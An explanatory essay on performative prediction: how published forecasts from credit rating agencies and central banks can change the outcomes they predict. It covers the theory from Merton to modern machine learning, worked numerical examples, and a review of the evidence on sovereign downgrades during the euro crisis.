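# Credit rating agencies and central bank forecasts: how influential predictions are governed, and what that suggests for AI

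## Predictions that change what they predict

Credit rating agencies are companies that grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay their debts. Central banks are public institutions that set a country's short-term interest rate, and many also publish forecasts of inflation, growth and sometimes their own future rate. Investors, lenders and governments act on these ratings and forecasts, and in doing so they can change the outcomes being predicted. For example, a government whose rating falls may have to pay more to borrow, which makes its debts harder to repay. Scholars have argued about such effects since the 1920s, and regulators and central bankers have tried various rules for managing them. AI systems that give forecasts and advice to very large numbers of people raise a similar problem, and ratings and central bank forecasts are among the few sources of evidence on how to govern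 it.

### What agencies and central banks publish

A rating agency sells an opinion about credit risk, the chance that a borrower will fail to pay. In its *Updated Investor Bulletin*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, cautions investors that a rating is "simply a prediction of the likelihood that an obligor will repay the obligation". The usual scale runs from AAA down to D, for default, and each step, such as from A to A-minus, is called a notch. Grades of BBB-minus and above are investment grade, and lower ones are speculative. A lower grade means the agency considers default more likely, but the grade does not give a percentage. Agencies rate companies, individual bonds and governments, and a government's rating is called a sovereign rating. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024), analysts start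 from past and current information and then weigh foreseeable events, such as changes in the business cycle.

Many agencies, including the largest, charge the borrowers they rate, an arrangement known as the issuer-pays model. SEC staff (2025) counted ten agencies on the US register at the end of 2024 and classed Fitch, Moody's and S&P as the large ones.

A central bank needs forecasts for its own work, because a change in its interest rate takes a year or more to have its full effect on prices. It publishes them to help the public understand why it raised or lowered its rate, and to shape expectations. The interest on a five-year loan depends heavily on what lenders expect the short-term rate to be over those five years, so a central bank that changes those expectations changes the cost of borrowing before it moves its own rate. Influence is therefore part of the purpose of a central bank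 forecast, whereas a rating agency presents itself as an observer.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the phenomenon its best-known name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He told a parable of a sound bank in 1932. A false rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and by the end of the week the bank has failed, making the rumour true. Merton observed that astronomers' predictions, by contrast, do not affect the orbit of Halley's comet. He also noted that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the start. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not occur.

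Current usage is a little wider than Merton's. Publishing a self-fulfilling forecast makes it more likely to come true, and publishing a self-defeating one makes it less likely. A traffic forecast can defeat itself when drivers who learn that a road is clear turn onto it and fill it. A central bank's forecast of high inflation can do the same if it leads the bank's policymakers to raise interest rates.

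Scholars have long disputed whether anyone can forecast accurately under such conditions. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the dispute to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. He thought that any forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that must invalidate it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, replied with a mathematical argument. Let R be the response function, which gives the outcome that follows from each possible published forecast. A forecast f comes true after publication if R(f) = f. Suppose that forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1 and that R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in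 the outcome. Then the graph of R runs from the left side of a square to the right side without a break, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

The argument proves that such a forecast exists but gives no method for finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a forecaster would need to know the whole response function, including how much the public will believe the forecast, and might never learn it. Whether such a forecast exists also depends on the assumptions. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a more general model of markets under uncertainty and found that an accurate public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

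### Stable and optimal predictors

Machine learning researchers took up the problem in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). Most of their field had assumed that a model's predictions don't change the world. The paper dropped that assumption and gave the subject its present name, calling a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is about. In its opening example, a small version of the sovereign debt problem, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and thereby makes default more likely.

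Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a predictor, meaning the settings that fix what a model will predict in every case. They replace the single fixed distribution D of ordinary statistics with D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once people start to act on θ. A loss function ℓ scores the error on each case, and the performative risk of θ is its average loss on data from D(θ).

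Write R(θ, θ′) for the average loss of predictor θ′ on the data that predictor θ brings about. (The letter R is no longer the response function from 1954.) The two central definitions are then short:

θ is stable if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ, θ′) for every alternative θ′.

θ is optimal if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ′, θ′) for every alternative θ′.

A predictor θ is stable if no other candidate does better on the data that exist while θ is in use. An analyst who collects those data and looks for a better predictor will find none and keep θ. A predictor is optimal if no other candidate does better when each is judged on the data its own use would produce, most of which nobody has seen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable point to an echo chamber, because the evidence available there never contradicts the predictor, even though a better one may exist.

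A forecast that matches the outcome it produces does not always have the smallest average error, as an example with a biased coin shows. The coin's chance of landing heads depends on the forecast and on a visible feature that takes the value +1 or −1. Suppose that when the feature is +1, the probability of heads is 70% plus one fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. These numbers fit the general formulas of Perdomo and colleagues. A forecast of 75% is stable, meaning that it matches the outcome it produces, since 70% plus a fifth of 25 points is 75%. But the forecast with the smallest average squared error is about 83%. That forecast is too high, since heads then comes up only about 77% of the time. Its average error is still slightly smaller than at 75%, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

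Repeated retraining is one way to reach a stable predictor. The analyst deploys a model, collects the data that follow, fits a new model to them and repeats. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this procedure converges on a single stable point when the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the predictor. Without these conditions, it can fail to converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is above one half and 1 whenever it is below, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

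### A firm whose default risk depends on its forecast

Suppose a firm's default risk is 2% plus 0.6 times the default risk an agency publishes for it. The 2% is the firm's risk when no agency publishes anything. The second term is the risk added when lenders read the forecast and charge the firm more interest.

| Published forecast | Default risk that follows |
|---|---|
| none | 2% |
| 0% | 2% |
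| 2% | 3.2% |
| 3.2% | 3.92% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 8% |

An agency that studies the firm in private will correctly estimate its risk at 2%. If it publishes that number, the risk becomes 3.2%, and over many such firms the agency will look too optimistic. If it raises its forecast to 3.2%, the risk rises to 3.92%. Each further correction closes 40% of the remaining gap, and the forecasts settle at 5%, the solution of f = 2% + 0.6f. This is the only forecast that proves accurate once published, and it is 3 percentage points above the risk the firm would have run if the agency had published nothing.

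The agency is honest and careful at every step. It revises towards the evidence, as a good forecaster should, and these revisions cause the firm's rise from 2% to 5%.

The stable forecast is also not the optimal one here. Score each forecast by its squared error, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. A forecast of 5% for a large group of such firms has an average error of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. A forecast of 0% has an average error of only 0.02, because 2% of the firms default and the rest repay as predicted. The 0% forecast is wrong, but it scores better because it leads to fewer defaults. The best-scoring forecast happens to be good for the firms with these numbers, but it need not be with others. Squared error rewards predictable outcomes, so if lenders reacted strongly enough to forecasts of high default risk, a forecast that made default certain could have the lowest error.

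A straight-line response this mild has a single stable forecast. A steeper or more curved response can have several, as in models of sovereign debt where the same country can settle at either a high or a low rating.

### Why accuracy does not reveal influence

A second firm has a default risk of 8% if the agency publishes nothing. The risk falls by 0.6 points for every point in the published forecast, because a public warning pushes its managers to cut spending and its creditors to grant more time. A third firm has a risk of 5% whatever anyone publishes. The accurate forecast for all three firms is 5%, and among many firms of each type 5% will default, so the agency's record is perfect in every case. Yet its forecast added 3 points of risk to the first firm, removed 3 points from the second and did nothing to the third. Nobody could tell these effects apart by comparing forecasts with outcomes,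 however long the record.

Forecasters often hope to change what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it. A rule that discouraged influential forecasts would stop useful warnings along with harmful forecasts.

The point holds well beyond straight-line examples. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that are well calibrated despite their influence. Calibration means that events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and the result covers a stronger version that must also hold within many subgroups. The forecaster may randomise, so the proof doesn't need to assume that outcomes respond smoothly to predictions. This goes further than the existence proofs of 1954. Perdomo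 notes that an observer looking at the resulting data might believe the predictor has no influence and is "just a great predictor".

Perdomo also proved that such predictions can pass every test of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. If an event's probability always equals the published forecast, a forecaster who gives everyone 50% is perfectly calibrated, but each outcome is a coin toss. A forecaster who gives everyone 100% is also perfectly calibrated and leaves no uncertainty. The first forecaster's record contains no evidence that this alternative exists.

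In medicine, acting on a model's predictions can harm patients and make the model more accurate at the same time. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and it withdraws treatment from patients with poor predicted survival, meaning those with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones who would have benefited, and they die sooner. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the model separates them better. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, the usual score for this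 ability, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, could rise by more than 0.1 while patients were being harmed. In other settings, the same rise went with a benefit to patients.

This matters for credit ratings because they are rankings. The SEC bulletin states that there is no agreed method for measuring their accuracy. Registered agencies must publish default rates for each grade, and readers would naturally judge an agency to be doing well if low-rated borrowers default much more often than high-rated ones. If a low grade itself pushes borrowers towards default, it will make the agency's results look better.

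Comparing a forecast's calibration in periods with and without its use can reveal whether it influences outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated on data from both before and after its introduction, using it has changed nothing, so it is useless for deciding treatment. For the firm in the table, the 5% forecast would fail a test on years when the agency published nothing, because only 2% of such firms defaulted in those years. The comparison works only if nothing else changed between the two periods. It also requires a period without the forecast, which seldom exists for large borrowers with long-standing public ratings.

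### Performative power

Since accuracy gives no measure of influence, influence needs a measure of its own. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed one with digital platforms in mind. Take a population U of people or firms and a set F of actions open to the predictor, such as the different forecasts it could publish. For each member u, let z(u) be that member's outcome as things stand, and let z_f(u) be the outcome if the predictor took action f. Choose a measure of distance between outcomes. Performative power is then

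P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over every u in U and E is the expected value. In words, for each possible action, take the expected distance between each member's outcome with the action and without it, and average over the population. The supremum is the largest of these averages, or the ceiling they approach if no single action attains it.

If the agency has published nothing about the firm in the table and may publish any figure up to 10%, it can change the firm's default risk by at most 6 points. That maximum is its performative power over the firm. Increases and decreases do not cancel out, so an agency that raises one firm's risk by 3 points and lowers another's by 3 points has moved them by 3 points on average, even though their average default rate has not changed.

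Estimating P is a problem of causal inference because a firm either receives the forecast or doesn't, so z(u) and z_f(u) can never both be observed. Researchers have to estimate the missing outcome, and simple comparisons mislead because agencies lower ratings when a borrower's finances are already getting worse. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) illustrates the difficulty with two cases that look alike from outside. In one, a teacher believes a pupil is gifted and teaches the pupil better, and the pupil does well. In the other, the pupil was gifted all along and the teacher noticed. The cases differ only in what would have happened if the teacher had believed something else. Researchers have tested whether the teacher's belief matters by picking pupils at random, telling their teachers that these pupils had unusual potential, and comparing their results with their classmates' at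 the end of the year. Nobody can assign sovereign ratings at random, so researchers who study ratings have to look for circumstances that come close to random assignment.

Performative power, P, is the largest average effect over all the available actions, so the effect of any single action is a lower bound on it. Correctly measuring the effect of the 5% forecast would give 3 points, half of what the agency could do. The bound applies to true effects averaged over the whole population under study. A badly designed comparison can overstate an action's effect, and a large effect on one fragile borrower is weak evidence of the average across a hundred borrowers.

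Biggs gives another reason to expect experiments to underestimate the effects of belief. Subjects suspect deception, so an experimenter's invented claim influences them less than a claim from a real authority would. In one experiment, people were more likely to download a song if they believed other users of a website liked it. Biggs infers that the effect would be far greater if they believed it was the most popular song in the country.

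Performative power also affects how a forecaster can succeed. Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning, which means fitting predictions to the world as it is, from steering, which means changing the world so that it is easier to predict. They prove that the less performative power a forecaster has, the less it can gain from steering, so a forecaster with little influence can do little better than learn. In their model of firms that score their users, a monopoly has the most power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none, because users who dislike one firm's scoring rule can switch to the other. A borrower is in a weaker position than these users because it may choose which agency to pay but not which ratings its lenders read.

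## Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain: downgrades in the euro crisis

Between 2009 and 2012, investors lost confidence in the debts of several countries that use the euro. Greece, Ireland and Portugal could no longer borrow at interest rates they could afford, so they took rescue loans from other European governments and the International Monetary Fund. Spain took a smaller European loan for its banks. Rating agencies repeatedly lowered all four countries' ratings. Sobolewski and Breidthardt (2011) reported that July that European politicians were calling the downgrades a self-fulfilling prophecy that made it harder for countries in rescue programmes to return to the markets. Economists who have tested this claim disagree about it.

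### Ratings and yields from 2009 to 2012

The yield on a government bond is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price, and is roughly the interest rate the government would pay on new loans. The spread is the gap between that yield and the yield on a safe benchmark, in Europe usually a German government bond. In the mid-1990s Greek yields were far above German ones, mainly because investors expected higher inflation in Greece, as Url (2012) explains in *Rating Agencies*. The spread nearly disappeared once Greece adopted the euro, and by 2003 the agencies had raised the country's rating to the equivalent of A-plus.

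S&P lowered Greece's rating from A to A-minus on 14 January 2009, and Spain and Ireland both lost their AAA ratings within the next three months. In October a newly elected Greek government announced that the year's budget deficit would be about 12.5% of GDP, far more than its predecessor had reported. All three large agencies downgraded Greece that December. The yield on ten-year Greek bonds averaged about 4.6% in October 2009 and 7.8% in April 2010. On 27 April S&P cut Greece by three notches to BB-plus, making it the first euro country with a speculative-grade rating. Greece and its lenders agreed on a rescue within a week.

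On 13 January 2012 S&P cut the ratings of nine euro countries at once and took the AAA rating from France and Austria, according to Fox Business' *Meet the Man Behind Europe's Debt Downgrades*. A few weeks later Greece made its private bondholders exchange their bonds for new ones worth much less, and S&P declared the country in selective default. The worst of the crisis passed after July 2012, when the president of the European Central Bank (ECB) promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the ECB offered to buy the bonds of governments that accepted its conditions. Spanish yields fell from nearly 7% in July to about 5.6% in October, even though S&P cut Spain's rating by two notches that month.

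| Country | S&P rating at the start of 2009 | S&P rating at the end of 2012 | Highest monthly average of the ten-year yield | First rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | A | B-minus | about 29% (February 2012) | May 2010 |
| Ireland | AAA | BBB-plus | about 12% (July 2011) | November 2010 |
| Portugal | AA-minus | BB | about 14% (January 2012) | April 2011 |
| Spain | AAA | BBB-minus | about 7% (July 2012) | June 2012, for banks only |

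### The downgrade loop

Critics of the agencies describe a loop in which each downgrade helps to cause the next. It starts with mechanical reliance, the laws, contracts and investment rules that force action when a rating changes. Some funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so their managers must sell when a country falls from BBB-minus to BB-plus, whatever they think of the country. Bank rules can have a similar effect. As Candelon, Gautier and Petit (2014) point out in *Market Power in the Credit Rating Industry*, the capital a bank must hold sometimes depends on the ratings of its assets, which makes downgraded bonds more expensive to keep. The sales lower the bonds' price and raise their yield.

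The ECB's collateral rules added to the pressure. Banks in the euro area borrow from the ECB by pledging bonds, and in early 2010 the ECB accepted a government's bonds only if at least one of its recognised agencies rated them BBB-minus or higher. Greek bonds still qualified after S&P's cut of 27 April because Moody's and Fitch had not yet cut them below that threshold. Another round of downgrades would have made them ineligible, and banks would have had to sell them or find cash elsewhere.

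On 3 May 2010 the ECB suspended its minimum rating requirement for Greek government bonds, citing the programme of budget cuts and reforms that Greece had just agreed with its lenders. When Moody's cut Greece to speculative grade six weeks later, banks could still use the bonds as collateral. The ECB made the same exception for Ireland in March 2011 and for Portugal that July.

The ECB had broken one link in the loop during the crisis, but Greek yields kept rising, from about 8% in May 2010 to about 12% in December. Perhaps the remaining links were strong enough to drive yields up, or perhaps investors doubted that Greece could pay and would have sold its bonds under any rules.

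The next step in the loop, from yields to the deficit, is slower, because the interest on existing bonds is fixed and a government pays the new rate only on debt it takes on or refinances. If a country has debt of 120% of GDP and refinances a sixth of it (20% of GDP) each year, one extra percentage point on its yield costs 0.2% of GDP in the first year. If the higher yield lasts and the debt ratio stays the same, the cost grows to 1.2% of GDP by the sixth year, when the country has replaced all its old debt.

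A downgrade can also weaken a country's economy. Url notes that agencies normally treat a country's rating as an upper limit for companies based there, so firms and banks may be downgraded too and pay more to borrow. Growth then slows, which reduces the tax revenue available to pay interest on the government's debt. Candelon and colleagues add that downgrading Greece could hurt other countries that investors considered weak and help those they considered strong, because investors moved their money from the weak to the strong.

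A downgrade can lead to another if it raises a government's borrowing costs and the agency finds a larger deficit at its next review. Moritz Kraemer, who led S&P's European sovereign ratings, has said that S&P does not take spreads into account. But the method S&P published in 2011 scored a government's interest payments as a share of its revenue, so a lasting rise in yields would worsen the score after a delay.

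### How far the ratings fell below the economic data

Worse finances would justify a lower rating in any case, so a test of the accusation needs an estimate of the rating each country should have had. Gärtner, Griesbach and Jung (2011), in *PIGS or Lambs*, built one from yearly data on 26 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for 1999 to 2010. They turned Fitch's year-end ratings into numbers, from 1 for D to 21 for AAA, and fitted this equation:

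R = α + β′X + γC + δP + λ(P × C) + ε

R is a country's rating in a given year. X is its economic data: growth, income per head, two measures of the budget balance, debt, inflation, the previous year's bond yield and euro membership. C equals 1 in 2009 and 2010 and 0 in other years. P equals 1 for Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain and 0 for other countries. ε is the part of the rating the equation leaves unexplained, and the other Greek letters are weights to be estimated. λ is the number of notches by which the four countries' ratings in the two crisis years differed from those of other countries with the same data.

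The estimate of δ was close to zero, which means Fitch had not treated the four countries differently before the crisis. The estimate of λ was −2.30, a shortfall of 2.30 notches. With a separate permanent level for each country, the shortfall shrank to 1.31 notches but remained statistically significant. The main equation's prediction was within one notch of the actual rating in 80% of cases.

They then asked whether investors reacted to the shortfall. They split each rating into the part the data predicted, the shortfall the four countries shared during the crisis, and an unexplained remainder, and related all three to the country's spread over Germany. Each notch of the predicted part was associated with a spread 0.42 points lower, and each notch of the shared shortfall with a spread 1.35 points higher, so the full 2.3 notches correspond to about 3.1 points. For the country with debt of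 120% of GDP, that means extra interest of 0.6% of GDP in the first year and 3.7% by the sixth.

The figure of 1.35 is weaker evidence than it seems. The shortfall variable is −2.30 for all four countries in both crisis years and zero everywhere else, so it can't show whether a larger shortfall goes with a larger spread. Multiplying 2.30 by 1.35 gives 3.1 points, which is just the amount by which spreads in those few cases exceeded what the rest of the equation would predict. That amount includes the effect of anything else that set the four countries apart in 2009 and 2010. The remaining unexplained part of the ratings does vary from case to case, and each notch of it was associated with only 0.23 points of spread. At that rate, 2.3 notches would add about half a point.

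Gärtner and colleagues also checked the direction of influence by running Granger tests on weekly data. These tests check whether past values of one series help to predict another. They never ruled out an influence of ratings on spreads, though that is much weaker evidence than finding one. In two of the four countries, they counted against an influence of spreads on ratings. Url objects that the tests are unreliable here because ratings change in occasional steps, which violates the tests' statistical assumptions.

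### What the shortfall might mean

An unexplained shortfall in a rating is not necessarily a mistake, because the agencies may have known something that the equation leaves out. The economists Christian Mulder and Roberto Perrelli raised this objection in 2001 to earlier work on the Asian crisis of 1997–98. Gärtner and colleagues concede that it also applies to their own work, since a downgrade that looks excessive may correctly anticipate later events.

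The Irish economist Karl Whelan listed troubled banks among the clear risks in euro-area debt, along with the precedent of making private lenders share the losses in Greece (Whelan 2011). Ireland's government had guaranteed its banks' debts in 2008, and the equation has no measure of such guarantees.

Researchers disagree about the evidence from the Asian crisis. Giovanni Ferri, Li-Gang Liu and Joseph Stiglitz (1999) found that the agencies failed to foresee the crisis and then cut some countries' ratings by more than their economic data justified, which would make the bad years worse. Nada Mora (2006) compared actual ratings with the predictions of a more detailed model and found that ratings were too high before the crisis and roughly in line with the data during it. By her account, the fall looked excessive because the agencies were correcting ratings that had started too high.

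The choice of benchmark can reverse the result. Fortune's *Europe to S&P Fitch Who Cares* (2012) described an analysis that compared ratings with the price of insurance against default and found that the agencies rated the troubled euro countries five to six notches too high. The same rating could therefore have been harsh judged by past economic data but lenient judged by the market.

### A threshold between recovery and default

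A mistaken downgrade does limited damage if the feedback between ratings and interest rates weakens with each round. Gärtner and Griesbach (2017), in *Rating Agencies, Self-Fulfilling Prophecy and Multiple Equilibria*, looked for a point beyond which each round is larger than the last. Using data on rich countries around the time of the crisis, they estimated a linear effect of interest rates on ratings and a nonlinear effect of ratings on interest rates. A downgrade near the top of the scale barely changes the interest rate, but further down each notch raises it by more than the one before.

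An invented example shows why the curve matters. Suppose a country's default risk, in percent, is 3.2 + 0.05f², capped at 100, where f is the risk an agency publishes. Two forecasts below 100% prove accurate once published, 4% and 16%. If the agency publishes 15%, the risk becomes about 14.5%. Publishing that figure lowers the risk to 13.6%, and further revisions bring it down to 4%. If the agency starts at 17% instead, the risk becomes 17.7%, and successive revisions raise it to 18.8%, 20.8%, 24.9%, 34.2%, 61.6% and finally 100%. A forecast of 16% is therefore accurate but acts as a threshold, because an error of one point in either direction determines whether the risk ends at 4% or 100%.

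Gärtner and Griesbach found that interest rates rose steeply enough as ratings fell for downgrades to become self-fulfilling. They estimated a stable outcome with excellent ratings and low interest rates, and a threshold beyond which a country slides towards insolvency. An earlier version, *Rating agencies, self-fulfilling prophecy and multiple equilibria* (2012), added that such a country might escape only with outside help. They advise governments to stay well within the A part of the rating scale. They estimated that Ireland's finances justified a cut of one or two notches between 2009 and 2011, while the three agencies cut its rating by seven to nine.

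The threshold is the least certain part of the result. It depends on the lower end of the curve, where rich countries provide few observations, nearly all from the same crisis. The curve also cannot establish cause, because a country in deep trouble will have a poor rating and a high yield even if neither affects the other.

### Evidence against a vicious circle

Url, an economist at the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, collected all 94 changes that the three agencies made to the ratings of Greece, Ireland, Spain and Portugal between December 1994 and July 2011. For each change, he measured how the spread had moved beforehand and how it moved over the next one and three months. Separating the earlier movement from the later one reduces the risk of mistaking the market's effect on ratings for the ratings' effect on the market.

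He found that ratings followed spreads. When a spread had widened by one point since an agency's last change, the agency cut the rating by an average of 1.3 notches. A downgrade of one notch then widened the spread by about 0.2 points after one month and 0.5 points after three. He concluded that these effects were too small to produce a vicious circle of downgrades and widening spreads. He also saw signs of herding, since an agency whose rating was above the average of the other two tended to lower it towards that average.

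Multiplying the two effects shows how the loop would run. A shock that widens the spread by one point leads to a cut of 1.3 notches, which adds between 0.26 and 0.65 points to the spread, which leads to a smaller cut, and so on. The additions shrink each round, and the spread ends up between 1.4 and 2.9 points wider in total. The default risk of the firm in the earlier example rose from 2% to 5% in the same way. On Url's estimates, then, downgrades could magnify a shock considerably, but they could not cause a spiral that feeds itself all the way to default. The effect would be much smaller if another of his estimates is right. When he took the other agencies' ratings into account, a one-point wider spread went with a cut of only about half a notch, which would bring the total widening to 1.3 points at most.

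Two features of the study limit what it can show about a crisis. First, it averages over 17 years of upgrades and downgrades, so it will miss an effect that becomes strong only near the bottom of the rating scale. Second, Url treated a few extreme cases separately, including two in which the spread widened over three months by more than five points beyond what his equation predicted. He had good statistical reasons, and he reports that the adjustment slightly raised the estimated effect of ratings, but a runaway loop would show up in just such cases.

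Other economists thought the accusation was misdirected. Whelan called European leaders' reaction to the downgrades "little short of hysterical messenger shooting". In *Europe's War on Downgrades*, Lawrence White, an economist at New York University, opposed restrictions on sovereign ratings. He said in a Dukascopy interview, *Lawrence J. White on Rating Agencies*, that agencies usually lag behind the markets and that most bond buyers are professionals who can judge which sources to trust. If White is right about the lag, a downgrade mostly repeats what bond prices already show. His argument about professional buyers is less persuasive where rules limit what those buyers may hold.

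Abrantes-Metz (2014), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Cause the European Sovereign Debt Crisis*, made the fullest case that the agencies reported the crisis rather than caused it. She argued that they have no private information about governments, and that the budgets of European states are under constant discussion. Even if every agency rated Greece AAA, nobody would expect it to borrow as cheaply as the United States. She also doubted that agencies had any reason to be harsh, because downgrading a government forces them to review, and often lower, many other ratings in the same country.

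Abrantes-Metz relied on a 2012 study by economists at Moody's of the price of insurance against default. Only 5% of the negative rating announcements on twelve euro countries coincided with a statistically significant change in that price, about what chance would produce. Negative announcements did affect smaller and less developed countries. Abrantes-Metz discloses that her husband was a managing director at Moody's, and the study came from the company being accused. The study can also miss the effect of downgrades that investors expect, because they sell before the announcement and the price then hardly moves on the day.

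The agencies defended themselves in similar terms. Torsten Hinrichs, head of S&P in Germany, said in July 2011 that agencies would lose credibility if they "kept silent" and that silence would unsettle markets more than ratings did, Sobolewski and Breidthardt report. In August 2012, Kraemer replied to Gärtner and Griesbach that they had confused correlation with causation, and that S&P had anticipated Greece's default well in advance. The objection about causation is serious, and their data can't fully rule it out. S&P's success in anticipating the default is weak evidence, since a self-fulfilling forecast would also have come true, and Merton expected a prophet to make this defence.

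### Agency judgment in the European Union since 1995

Newer data help show whether the finding holds beyond a few countries in two bad years. Afonso, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign Ratings and Risk Pricing, Agency Divergences in the European Union*, studied the ratings of all 27 EU members from 1995 to 2024. They used eight economic and fiscal measures to predict each country's rating and treated the difference between the actual and predicted ratings as the agencies' own judgment. They then compared the predicted ratings and this judgment with spreads over German bonds in 19 euro countries from 1999 onwards. They reported the results in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

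A rating one notch better than predicted went with a spread about 52 basis points lower, or 31 after controlling for the previous year's economic conditions. Judgment against a country seemed to matter more than judgment in its favor. A rating one notch below the prediction went with a spread 64 basis points higher, while one notch above went with a spread 43 points lower. The association was also stronger for countries with debt above 100% of GDP, at 64 basis points compared with 44 for countries with less debt. This fits the idea of a loop that grows more dangerous as debt rises, although the evidence is associational rather than causal.

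They also argue that the difference reflects judgment, citing as confirmation that more flexible machine learning models predict ratings almost perfectly from the same eight measures. This inference seems backwards. If the economic data determine ratings that closely, then most of what the simpler model counts as judgment is the agencies' ordinary response to those data, which is too complicated for that model to capture. If the flexible models have merely memorised the ratings, their success is not evidence for or against judgment.

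Applying each study's estimate to the same shortfall of 2.3 notches, for the country with debt of 120% of GDP, shows how far apart they are:

| Estimate | Effect of one notch on the spread (points) | Effect of 2.3 notches (points) | Extra interest in year 1 (% of GDP) | Extra interest in year 6 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gärtner and colleagues, shared shortfall | 1.35 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
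| Gärtner and colleagues, other unexplained part | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Url, after three months | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Afonso and colleagues, same year | 0.52 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Afonso and colleagues, with the previous year's conditions | 0.31 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Four of the five estimates put the effect between about half a point and 1.2 points. The fifth, an outlier, is based on a few cases from the crisis. Either ratings matter far more in a crisis, or the estimate includes effects of the crisis that had nothing to do with ratings. Studies of this design can't show which is true, so researchers have turned to accidents and rule changes that moved ratings for reasons unrelated to the economy.

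### Why a rating can matter without containing news

*Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Arnoud Boot, Todd Milbourn and Anjolein Schmeits, 2006) shows how a rating could affect a borrower even if it contains no new information, contrary to what the messenger argument assumes. In the paper's model, a company can invest safely or gamble. If lenders expect it to gamble, they charge a high interest rate, which makes gambling the better choice for the company. If they expect it to invest safely, they charge a low rate, and it does. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so lenders need a public signal to settle on one. A rating can be that signal if enough investors have to follow it, because the others then do best to follow it too.

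The same reasoning applies to a government that must renew loans from 100 equal lenders and will default if more than 40 refuse. Suppose a downgrade to BB-plus reveals nothing new about the economy, but rules require some lenders to leave at that rating. If the rules bind 50 lenders, the downgrade causes a default, and the other 50 should leave too, however sound they believe the country to be. If the rules bind only 30, the government survives as long as at least 60 of the other 70 stay. But each of those 70 now has to guess what the others will do, because 11 more refusals would cause a default.

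The ECB's offer in 2012 to buy bonds reassured lenders about what other lenders would do. Those who believe that a central bank will step in no longer need to worry that others will stop lending, which may be why Spanish yields fell in the same month as Spain's two-notch downgrade.

Gustavo Manso's *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2013) models a company that pays more interest when its rating falls, and whose owners default once keeping the company is no longer worth the debt payments. If the agency expects an early default, it gives a low rating, which raises the interest bill and leads the owners to default early. If it expects a later default, it gives a higher rating and the company survives for longer, so either rating proves accurate. Similarly, in the invented example with the threshold, a forecast of 4% and a forecast of 100% are both correct once published, and the agency's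 choice between them decides whether the country survives.

Manso concluded that agencies should consider a borrower's chances of survival as well as the accuracy of their ratings. He also found that a small change in the borrower's finances may force an accurate agency to cut a rating by several notches, or may lead to an immediate default. In the example, if the country's risk of default without any rating rises from 3.2% to 5%, the only accurate forecast below 100% is 10%. If it rises to 5.1%, no forecast below 100% is accurate.

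His advice is hard to follow. An agency would need to know how lenders will respond to each possible rating, and Palacio-Vera raises the same objection to accurate public forecasts in general. If the agency wrongly believes that the milder rating would prove accurate, it will mislead the lenders who rely on its ratings. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an agency had chosen the milder of two accurate ratings or inflated its rating to please a client.

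### Governments that act on their ratings

A downgrade may also make default less likely by frightening a government into saving money. Url describes the theory that markets discipline governments, in which rising spreads signal that a budget is unsustainable and give the government a reason to correct it before lenders refuse to lend. If ratings work the same way, a harsh rating can be self-defeating as a prediction. The French government announced two rounds of savings in the second half of 2011 while trying to keep its AAA rating, but S&P downgraded it in January 2012 anyway.

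Spending cuts reduce borrowing, but they can also shrink output and tax revenue, so that debt grows relative to the economy. When S&P downgraded the nine countries in January 2012, it warned that austerity alone could be self-defeating. Six months later Kraemer rejected the claim that S&P favoured budget cuts. According to Odion-Esene, he said the claim assumed that agencies had the desire and the ability to prescribe policy to whole societies.

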